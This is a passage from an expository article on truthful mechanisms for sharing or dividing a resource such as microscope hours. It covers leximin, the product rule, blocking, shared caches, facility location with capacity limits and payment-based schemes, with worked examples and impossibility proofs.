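| Ben | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Cleo | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| Dan | 2, 3, 6 |
| Eve | 2, 4, 7 |
| Finn | 2, 5, 8 |

Exactly three users want each hour, so if the manager opens two hours, the six users' utilities add up to six hours. Their product is highest when they are all equal, which she can achieve by opening the first and second hours so that everyone gets one hour.

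Suppose Ada leaves the first hour off her list. That hour then appears to serve only two users, while every other hour serves three. The product is highest if the manager closes the first hour and opens 30 minutes of the second hour and 15 minutes of each of the last six. Ada gets 90 minutes, while Ben and Cleo drop to 45 minutes each. Blocking does not deter her, because the hour she left off is closed anyway.

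Both rules guarantee each individual the same fraction of her wanted time, but the product rule also protects groups. Ada's 19 colleagues make up 95% of the users, and they get 95% of the open time. Bei, Lu and Suksompong prove that under the product rule, if the members of a group have enough wanted time in common, their average utility is at least the group's proportional part of the open time. The product rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' utilities, and rules that replace the logarithm with another smooth function lack even a weaker version of this property. Lu, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Approval-Based Voting with Mixed Goods*, study similar guarantees for votes on a mixture of divisible and indivisible goods.

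Leximin treats 19 users with identical wishes as if they were one person. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that if two users submit the same list, either can withdraw without changing the outcome. They think this is reasonable if a club has to offer every member some important training, but not if a city is dividing a budget or a broadcaster is dividing its airtime.

### What happens without blocking

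If the manager cannot keep users out, leximin is no longer truthful. Suppose Ada wants 8:00 to 15:30 and Ben wants 13:00 to 18:00. If both are honest, each gets 3 hours 45 minutes. If Ada claims only 8:00 to 13:00, their lists no longer overlap, so the manager opens two and a half hours from each, for example 10:30 to 15:30. Ada can use all five hours. If the manager could keep her out, she would have to leave at 13:00 and get only two and a half hours.

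Bei, Lu and Suksompong prove that no other rule avoids this problem without giving something up. Without blocking, no truthful, Pareto optimal and position-oblivious mechanism can guarantee every user a positive fraction of her wanted time, however small. This holds for every α between 0 and 1, even with two users. For five open hours, the proof runs as follows:

1. Ada wants the morning and Ben wants the afternoon, five hours each. The guarantee means that both must get something. Say the manager opens two morning hours and three afternoon hours.
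2. Now Ben also wants those two morning hours. By reporting only the afternoon, he could get five useful hours, so a truthful rule must give him five when he is honest. Every open hour is then on his list, and Ada can use at most the two hours that they both want.
3. Next, Ada wants only the other three morning hours, while Ben's wishes stay the same. The guarantee gives Ada some of this time, say one hour. The other four open hours are on Ben's list.
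4. Finally, Ada also wants two of those four hours. By reporting as in step 3, she could get three useful hours, so a truthful rule must give her at least three.

In steps 2 and 4, Ada wants five hours, Ben wants seven, and they have two in common. A position-oblivious rule must give Ada the same amount of time in both cases, but she gets at most two hours in step 2 and at least three in step 4. Different opening hours in steps 1 and 3 would lead to the same contradiction. Bei, Lu and Suksompong left open whether a rule could succeed if it did not have to be Pareto optimal or position oblivious.

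### Fixed sessions

The problem is easier if the manager chooses among fixed sessions and any one of them can use up the whole limit. Suppose the laboratory can pay for one session a week, and the manager chooses the fraction of weeks in which it is held on each day. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin use this model.

Leximin still needs blocking to be truthful here. Suppose Ada can come on Monday or Tuesday, Ben only on Tuesday and Cleo only on Wednesday. Leximin alternates between Tuesday and Wednesday, so Ada can attend half of the sessions. If she claims that she can come only on Monday, each day gets a third of the sessions, and she can attend two thirds of them by coming on both Monday and Tuesday. With blocking, the manager would turn her away on Tuesdays, and she could attend only a third.

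The *conditional utilitarian rule* works without blocking. Each of the n users controls 1/n of the weeks and assigns them to the most popular session she can attend. Ada and Ben choose Tuesday and Cleo chooses Wednesday, so Ada can attend two thirds of the sessions without lying. A user who conceals a session makes the others less likely to choose it, and a user who claims one she cannot attend may lead them to choose it. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that the rule is truthful, and every user can attend at least 1/n of the sessions.

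With up to four users, the rule is also Pareto optimal. The same is true for any number of users if the sessions can be ordered so that those each user can attend are consecutive, such as Tuesday to Thursday. But in cake sharing, the impossibility already holds for two users, because the time they both want may be too short to fill the limit.

Fixed sessions also lead to an impossibility when wishes are arbitrary and groups are larger. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2021 that no truthful and Pareto optimal rule gives everyone a positive utility. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, therefore ask how much a user can gain by lying when the manager cannot block. No lie can more than double a user's utility under the product rule, but under leximin the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of sessions. So a manager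 who cannot block may prefer the product rule, while one who can block has reason to choose leximin.

The limit of two follows from three inequalities. Let rⱼ be user j's true utility after Ada lies, divided by j's utility when everyone is honest.

1. The honest outcome maximises the product of true utilities, so the n ratios rⱼ add up to at most n.
2. Adding one user to the product rule cannot reduce the product of the others' utilities by more than a factor of e. This is the same kind of bound that lets agents keep at least 1/e of their share in Cole and colleagues' partial allocation mechanism. The product of the other users' ratios is therefore at least 1/e.
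3. An average is at least as large as the corresponding geometric mean, so the other n − 1 ratios add up to at least (n − 1)e^(−1/(n−1)), which is more than n − 2.

Ada's own ratio must therefore be less than 2. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that no rule with the product rule's guarantee for the average utility of groups has a lower limit than the product rule. In almost every case they simulated, someone could gain by lying under either rule, but the gains under the product rule were never large.

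### Where a manager can block

Blocking is easy if users need permission to enter. A booking system can refuse to unlock a conference room for someone who said she was unavailable, and a computer can deny a user access to files. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin contrast cable television, where a broadcaster can exclude individual viewers, with over-the-air broadcasts, where it cannot. A city cannot easily keep a resident from enjoying a clean street, even if she claimed not to care about it.

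In cake sharing, blocking does not harm honest users, because the manager keeps them out only when they have no use for the microscope. Blocking may still be awkward if Ada's plans change and she is barred from the microscope while her colleagues are using it.

### Free riders in a shared memory

In some problems, the threat works only if the manager also takes something useful away from honest users. In *Fair and Efficient Memory Sharing*, Friedman, Gkatzelis and colleagues consider n users who share a fast cache memory of n equal blocks. Each user has a private file that nobody else wants, and there is also a large public file. Each user values a block of her private file at 1 and a block of the public file at an amount only she knows.

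Suppose Ada and Ben both value a public block at 0.75. If each stores a private block, each gets 1. If they store two different blocks of the public file, both can read both blocks and each gets 1.5. But if only Ada stores a public block, Ben gets 1 from his private block and 0.75 from Ada's public block, or 1.75 in total. He therefore has a reason to understate his interest in the public file. A real system may estimate these values from users' requests, and Ben can distort the estimate by sending many unnecessary requests for his private file.

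Friedman and colleagues require a truthful mechanism to treat users alike and give each of them at least as much as she would get from a block of her own. They call an outcome 80% efficient, for example, if no other outcome would make every user more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as well off.

If the system can leave memory empty but cannot block one user without blocking the other, no such mechanism can guarantee two users more than 50% efficiency:

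1. Ada values a public block at 1.01 and Ben values it at 0. Each must get at least the value of a block of their own, so the memory has to hold one public block and one block of Ben's private file.
2. Now Ben values a public block at 0.99. If he reported 0, he would get 1.99, so a truthful mechanism must give him at least that. Ada must still get 1.01, and the only way to satisfy both is to keep the same files.
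3. Finally, both value a public block at 0.99. If Ada's true value were 1.01, she would get 1.01 in step 2, and she must not gain by reporting 0.99. The new outcome can therefore be worth at most 1.01 to her, and by symmetry at most 1.01 to Ben. If the memory held two public blocks, each would get 1.98.

A system that can block users individually can do much better. Friedman and colleagues designed a mechanism for two users that is 83% efficient, and proved that none can reach 91%. For any number of users, their *Opt-Out* mechanism is about 63% efficient. It first fills the memory with the public file. If a user prefers one block of her private file to all the public data in memory, she gets that block in place of a public one and loses access to the public file. The mechanism repeats this step until nobody else wants to make this trade.

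Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo value a public block at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. Three public blocks are worth only 0.6 to Ada, so she leaves with a private block, which is worth 1. The two remaining public blocks are worth 1.2 to Ben and 2.4 to Cleo, so both stay. If Ben claimed to have no interest in the public file, he would also leave and get only the 1 from his private block. Without blocking, he would get 1.6, because he could still read the public block that Cleo kept. Blocking removes Ben's incentive to lie, but Ada loses 0.4 because she can't read the two public blocks.

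The mechanism does worst when each user in turn is just willing to leave. With three users, this happens if they value a public block at 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The first user leaves because three public blocks are worth exactly 1 to her. The second then leaves because two blocks are worth exactly 1 to him, and the third because one block is worth exactly 1 to her. Everyone ends up with a private file, although all three could have gained by sharing.

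### Sharing a telescope for many nights

Cake sharing assumes that a user places equal value on every hour she wants. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets values vary in a model where users share a resource repeatedly. For example, a telescope may be able to run on at most a fraction α of nights. Several research groups can use the data from the same night, and the manager can exclude a group by delaying its access.

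Each group receives a budget of artificial credits that it can spend only on telescope nights. On each night, the groups report how many credits the data are worth to them, and a cost-sharing rule decides whether the telescope runs and who pays. One such rule, due to Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker, divides the cost equally among the groups and removes any group that is unwilling to pay its share. It repeats this with the remaining groups until all of them are willing to pay. If no groups are left, the telescope stays closed.

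Onyeze and colleagues assume that the values on different nights are independent draws from the same distribution. They find an approximate equilibrium in which each group multiplies its true values by a fixed factor, chosen so that its credits last until the end. The outcome is approximately in the *core*, meaning that no set of groups could make all its members better off by taking its own share of the nights and choosing which ones. The equilibrium is a weaker incentive guarantee than truthfulness, because a group may do better with another strategy if the others depart from it.

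The error can be as large as H − 1, where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n for n groups. Suppose a night costs one credit and three groups value it at just under 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The third group refuses to pay a third of the cost, the second then refuses to pay half, and the first refuses to pay all of it. The telescope stays closed, although the night is worth almost 11/6 credits in total. The loss is close to 11/6 − 1 = 5/6, which is H − 1 for three groups. The same pattern of values is the worst case for the Opt-Out mechanism.

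### Consecutive hours and expensive hours

A schedule of many short periods may be useless to someone with a long experiment. In the example with six users, Ada's lie led to a schedule with six separate 15-minute allowances. The manager can often join periods by choosing which part of each interval to open, as she did for Ada and Ben with 9:15 to 14:15.

But if the manager must always open a single block, she cannot guarantee that everyone gets some time. Suppose one user wants only 8:00 to 8:30 and another wants only 17:30 to 18:00. Even a nine-hour block leaves out at least half an hour at one end of the day, so one of the two gets nothing. If she could divide the nine hours freely, leximin would give both users everything they want. It would also guarantee any two users at least 82% of the time they want.

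Some hours may also cost more than others, for example if the technician charges more in the morning. Bei, Lu and Suksompong adapt leximin to a fixed budget by dividing the day wherever the hourly cost changes and applying the rule separately to each part. If the budget covers a fraction α of the whole day's cost, the manager opens at most a fraction α of each part. The adapted rule is still truthful and guarantees the same fraction of each user's wanted time, but it is no longer Pareto optimal. Suppose morning hours cost twice as much as afternoon hours, the budget covers half the day's cost, and everyone wants only the afternoon. The budget would cover the whole afternoon, but the adapted rule opens only half of it.

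## Deciding whether to close, share or divide

Four facts about a resource determine which model applies to it.

- *Whether one person's use hinders another's.* If only one user can operate the microscope at a time, its hours are a cake to divide. If everyone can study the same images on a screen, the users can share the hours, and the manager only has to decide which ones to open.
- *Whether the manager can keep people out.* Exclusive hours mean little without a lock or a booking system. For shared hours, leximin is truthful only if the manager can block users, as *Truthful Cake Sharing* shows.
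- *Whether the hours must be consecutive.* If the technician comes once a day, the manager chooses a single block. If the technician can come and go, she can open any set of hours up to a limit.
- *Whether users want the chosen time or want to avoid it.* If they want it nearby, the manager can use the median. If they want to avoid it, a deterministic truthful rule can choose between at most two moments.

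| What the manager decides | Truthful rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets which exclusive hours, if each hour is either useful or useless to a user | Lowest average first | Each of n users gets at least 1/n of the hours she wants |
| Which hours to open to everyone, up to a fraction α of the day, with blocking | Leximin | Each user gets at least α/(n − (n − 1)α) of the hours she wants |
| When to open one block that is as long as each user's session | Median start | The time lost is at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum |
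| One time that users want nearby | Median | The total distance is as low as possible |
| One moment that users want to avoid | Majority vote between the ends of the day | The total distance is at least a third of the maximum |

### Why the guarantees are hard to compare

Some of these guarantees are shares, which compare what a user gets with everything she wants, even if no schedule could give her that much. Others are ratios, which compare the result for the whole group with the best possible result for the same reports.

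A rule can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Ada wanted 8:00 to 10:30, Ben wanted the rest of the day and five hours could be open, leximin gave Ben only a third of what he wanted. Its ratio is still 1, because no schedule has a higher total. The median also has a ratio of 1 for social cost, but if nineteen users want a run at 8:00 and one wants it at 18:00, the median gives that one user the worst possible time.

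Ratios also depend on whether the manager counts losses or gains. Suppose two users want five hours each, the best schedule gives them nine useful hours in total, and a rule gives them eight. The rule loses two hours and the best schedule loses one, so the rule's ratio for lost time is 2, but it provides eight ninths of the maximum useful time. Deligkas and colleagues found that, for a single block, the median's guarantee is much weaker for time covered than for time lost. A manager comparing two rules has to use the same measure for both.

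### A facility with limited room

Some resources fall between sharing and dividing because only some of the people who want them can share them. For example, a daily microscope session may have room for two people when five want to come. *The Capacity Constrained Facility Location problem* (Aziz, Chan and colleagues, 2018) studies a facility that can serve only k of n agents. In the microscope example, the manager chooses the time, and the users then decide whether to come. The places go to the k users whose true ideal times are closest to the chosen time, as if they arrived first. A user who gets a place has a benefit of 1 minus the distance between her ideal time and the chosen time, and everyone else has zero.

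Limited room gives users new reasons to lie. Suppose the manager chooses between sessions at 10:30 and 15:30 by picking the one closer to the time Ada reports. This rule is truthful when there is room for everyone. Now suppose there isn't, and Ada wants 11:45 while all the others want 10:30. If she is honest, the session starts at 10:30 and the others fill it. If she reports 16:00, it starts at 15:30. That is further from her ideal, but she is closer to it than anyone else, so she gets a place.

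Aziz and colleagues prove that when k is less than n, a deterministic rule is truthful exactly when it is a *generalised median*, meaning a rule given by the min–max formula for locating one facility. These rules include the median and all of Moulin's phantom rules. Under a generalised median, a lie either leaves the session where it is or moves it further from the liar in the same direction, so it cannot help her get a place. When there is room for everyone and users always prefer the closer time, other rules are also truthful, such as the choice between 10:30 and 15:30, but none of them is truthful when room is limited.

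A manager who maximised the total benefit would also give users a reason to lie, unless k is 1 or n. Suppose there are two places, and Ada wants 10:30, Ben 11:00, Cleo 15:00 and Dan 15:20. The best session serves Cleo and Dan, because their ideal times are closest together. If Ada reports 10:50, her time and Ben's appear even closer, so the manager moves the session to the morning and Ada gets a place.

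If the number of places, k, is at most about half the number of users, n, no truthful rule has a better guarantee than the median. The highest possible total benefit is at most 2k/(k + 1) times the median's. For five users and two places, this bound is 4/3, and it is reached when two users want 8:00, one wants 13:00 and two want 18:00. The median session, at 13:00, is worth 1 to the middle user and 1/2 to the other user who gets a place, for a total of 3/2. A session at 8:00 would be worth 1 to each of the two users who want that time, for a total of 2.

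The manager might prefer to decide who gets a place instead of leaving it to the queue. Aziz and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can then be truthful and treat users alike:

1. Suppose everyone reports 15:30. There are too few places, so someone, say Ben, is left out, while someone else, say Ada, gets in.
2. If Ben could get in by reporting 13:00 instead, he would lie. So a user who reports 13:00 while everyone else reports 15:30 must not get a place.
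3. Because the rule treats users alike, the same applies to Ada. But if she really wants 13:00 and the others want 15:30, she can get in by reporting 15:30 too.

This decision turns away people who want to come, which blocking under leximin does not do. The manager could avoid the problem by drawing k users at random before collecting any reports, then holding the session at the median of their ideal times.

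Adding a second facility does not necessarily make truthful allocation easier. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits*, considers two equal facilities that together have exactly enough room for everyone. Only one rule is truthful, Pareto optimal and anonymous, and it places the facilities at the two middle reported locations. If there is any spare room, or one facility is larger, no rule has all three properties.

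### Letting the reports choose between dividing and sharing

So far, the manager has known from the start whether to divide or share the hours. Suppose she instead works out both outcomes from the reports and picks the one with the higher total reported utility. This combined rule may not be truthful, even if each rule is truthful on its own. The following example is an original illustration, not a published result.

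Ada wants [0, 0.6], which is 8:00 to 14:00. Ben and Cleo both want [0.6, 1], which is 14:00 to 18:00. The manager can divide the day into exclusive hours with Chen and colleagues' mechanism, which serves the group with the lowest average first. Alternatively, she can use leximin to open up to 5.2 hours for everyone, so α = 0.52. The useful hours according to the reports are:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
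|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest, division | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone is honest, common use | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Ben claims the whole day, division | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Ben claims the whole day, common use | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 10.4 |

If everyone is honest, the manager divides the day and Ben gets two hours. If he claims to want the whole day, every open hour appears useful to him, so common use has the higher reported total. The manager then opens 2.6 hours of the morning period that Ada wants and 2.6 hours of the afternoon. Ben can use only the afternoon hours, but he still gains 36 minutes. Blocking does not stop him, because he asked for every hour. Ada's useful time falls from 6 hours to 2.6, and the group's true total falls from 10 hours to 7.8.

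Ben could not gain from this lie under either rule alone. Under leximin, he gets 2.6 useful hours whether he lies or not. Under the division mechanism, he would get 3 hours 20 minutes, but only 40 minutes of them in the afternoon. The risk of receiving useless hours normally deters such lies, but not here, because the lie also makes the manager switch to common use.

### The same problem in auctions

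Mu’alem and Nisan (2002), in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a similar failure in auctions. In their setting, the auctioneer knows which items each bidder wants but not how much she would pay. A truthful auction must be *monotone*, meaning that a winning bidder still wins if she raises her bid. But if the auctioneer runs two monotone rules and keeps the result with the higher total value, the combined rule may not be monotone.

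In a simplified version of their example, one microscope session is for sale, Ben bids €5 and Cleo bids €40. The auctioneer compares two rules:

- *Rule A* sells to Ada if she bids at least €20, and otherwise to Ben.
- *Rule B* sells to Ben if Ada bids less than €25, to Cleo if Ada bids at least €25 but less than €50, and to Ada if she bids €50 or more.

If Ada bids €22, rule A sells to her and rule B sells to Ben, whose bid is lower, so Ada wins. If she bids €30, rule A still sells to her, but rule B now sells to Cleo, who values the session at €40, so Ada loses. No price can make this truthful, because someone who values the session at €30 would bid €22 to get it at any price that is low enough for someone who values it at €22.

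The comparison is safe if both rules are *bitonic*, which roughly means that raising a bid never increases the total value while the bidder is losing and never reduces it while she is winning. Rule B is not bitonic, because Ada's losing bid can raise the total from €5 to €40. Some common auction rules are bitonic, including one that accepts bids in order of size as long as the items are still available. Mu’alem and Nisan's theorem does not apply to the microscope, where users pay nothing and can lie about which hours they want. But Ben's lie worked in a similar way, by raising the reported total for common use without giving him any more useful time under that rule.

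### Research on related choices

No published mechanism appears to use reports to choose between exclusive and common hours for the same day. Research on similar choices is also scarce. When Dutta, Kar and Weymark (2020) wrote *Strategy-Proof Club Formation with Indivisible Club Facilities*, they knew of only three other papers on truthful rules for *club goods*, which members share and outsiders cannot use.

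The closest example is the shared cache studied by Friedman and colleagues, where users' reports determine how memory is divided between private files and a public one. The simplest truthful rule gives each of the n users one block for whichever file she prefers, but it is only 1/n efficient, compared with about 63% for the Opt-Out mechanism of Friedman and colleagues.

Dutta and colleagues let the reports decide who shares a facility and who gets one alone. All facilities cost the same, and the users of each must cover its cost exactly. Sharing also causes each user a congestion cost that depends on private information. If this cost rises steadily with how much a user dislikes company, no truthful rule can always minimise the total cost. Suppose a microscope costs €100,000 and two research groups, led by Ada and Ben, need one:

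1. While the groups share, their contributions cannot depend on their reports, because each would submit whatever report lowered its own contribution. One group, say Ada's, must therefore pay at least €50,000.
2. Suppose sharing would cost Ada's group €60,000 in delays and Ben's group nothing. One microscope is then cheaper overall than two, so the groups share, and Ada's group bears a total cost of at least €110,000.
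3. If Ada claims that the delays would cost €120,000, the rule must buy two microscopes. Her group pays €100,000 for its own and saves at least €10,000.

This lie raises the true total cost from €160,000 to €200,000. The problem disappears if each user doesn't mind sharing with up to some number of people, but would rather pay for a whole microscope than share with more. The users can then take turns, in a fixed order, narrowing the cheapest arrangements down to the ones they like best.

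*The Strategy-Proof Provision of Public Goods under Congestion and Crowding Preferences* (Jackson and Nicolò, 2001) considers rules that choose both a facility's location and its users. People care about the location and how many others use the facility. If a rule is truthful and Pareto optimal, and non-users cannot affect the outcome, it must always admit the same number of users. If everyone prefers fewer other users, that number is one and the rule is a dictatorship. If everyone prefers more, for example because users split the cost, everyone must take part, including people who would rather stay away.

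When people are free to stay away, it is hard to get them to report their preferences truthfully, because they can use the threat of staying away to bargain. Suppose Ada chooses the time of a joint run after Ben tells her when he would come. She likes 8:00 best, but it matters more to her that Ben comes. Ben likes 18:00 best and would come at 14:00 or later. If he says so, she chooses 14:00. If he falsely says that he would come only at 16:00 or later, she chooses 16:00, which he prefers.

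The number of users can vary if the facility is already fixed. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2019 rule by Long in which people join a club in a set order until an existing member objects. This rule is truthful and Pareto optimal, and nobody is forced to join.

### Choosing the mode before collecting reports

A manager can prevent lies like Ben's by using only public facts, such as how many people can use the machine at once, to choose between division and common use. The users' reports then affect only the schedule within the chosen mode, so the rule remains truthful. However, she will sometimes choose the worse mode.

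Suppose three users can use the resource in common for up to 5.2 hours. If all three want the same 5.2 hours, common use gives them 15.6 useful hours in total, while division gives 5.2. If each wants a different third of the day, division gives 10 useful hours in total, while common use gives 5.2.

No other reports lead to a larger proportional loss. Dividing provides a total equal to all the time that anyone wants, and sharing can count each of those hours at most n times, so always dividing achieves at least 1/n of the better mode's total. Leximin fills as much of the open time as it can with hours that somebody wants, so always sharing achieves at least a fraction α of the better mode's total.

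The manager can improve on both with a universally truthful lottery, which chooses the mode at random before she sees any reports. With three users and α = 0.52, she could divide with probability 42% and share otherwise. The expected total is then at least 72% of the better mode's total, whatever the users want.

### Voting between two fixed schedules

The manager could instead write two complete schedules in advance and let the users vote. One might give Ada 8:00 to 14:00, Ben 14:00 to 16:00 and Cleo 16:00 to 18:00. The other might open the microscope to everyone from 11:24 to 16:36. Majority voting is truthful when there are only two options.

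But a vote does not measure how much each user would gain or lose. Ben and Cleo would each gain 36 minutes from common use, so it would win by two votes to one, although Ada would lose 3 hours 24 minutes. The manager could protect Ada by requiring a unanimous vote to leave the exclusive schedule, but then one user could block a change that helps nineteen others.

The schedules must not depend on the reports, or users could lie to change the options. They should also specify who may use each hour, because when a session has limited room, a user's best vote may depend on who else will come, as it did when Ada chose between 10:30 and 15:30.

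### Charging for the effect on others

If the users can pay, the manager can choose the schedule with the highest total value and charge each user for the loss she causes the others. Suppose every useful hour is worth €10 to each user. In the original example, division is worth €100 in total. The best common schedule opens the whole afternoon and 72 minutes of the morning, and is worth €92. The manager therefore divides the day, with these results:

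| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of hours | €60 | €20 | €20 |
| Charge | €40 | €20 | €20 |
| Value after the charge | €20 | €0 | €0 |

Ada pays €40 because, without her, Ben and Cleo would share the whole afternoon, which is worth €80 to them instead of €40. If Ben claims the whole day, common use appears to be worth €104, so the manager switches to it. Ben gets at most four useful hours, worth €40. But Ada and Cleo's total falls to €52, compared with €100 without him, so he pays €48. He ends up at least €8 worse off than if he had been honest.

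These charges cost the group €80 of the €100 in value. The manager cannot simply return the money, because a refund that depends on the reports may give users a new reason to lie. Jackson and Nicolò note that such schemes generally cannot be truthful and efficient while balancing the budget and leaving everyone willing to take part.

The manager would also have to give up leximin. When Ada wanted the morning and 19 colleagues wanted the afternoon, leximin split the five open hours equally between the two periods. Without Ada, each colleague would have two and a half more hours, so she would owe €475 for hours worth €25 to her. If she claimed to want the afternoon, she would pay nothing, so she would do better to lie. The charges remove the incentive to lie only if the manager maximises the total value, which here means opening the whole afternoon and giving Ada nothing.

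A mechanism can also combine payments with exclusion. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) considers projects whose value to one person may depend on what others know. For example, a new detector is worth more to everyone if one user knows that it is reliable. Under certain conditions on how this information affects values, a mechanism that can charge and exclude people guarantees at least a quarter of the highest possible total value. Under this mechanism, honesty is each person's best choice as long as the others are honest.

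Users who don't exchange money may still be able to return capacity to each other over time. *Credit Fairness* (2026) studies shared pools, such as supercomputers, to which each agent contributes a fixed amount of capacity while her needs change from round to round. The standard rule maximises the lowest utility in each round, relative to what the agents contributed. It is truthful, but over many rounds some agents may benefit much more than others. The paper proposes LendRecoup, a Pareto-efficient mechanism that lets agents recover capacity they lent in earlier rounds.
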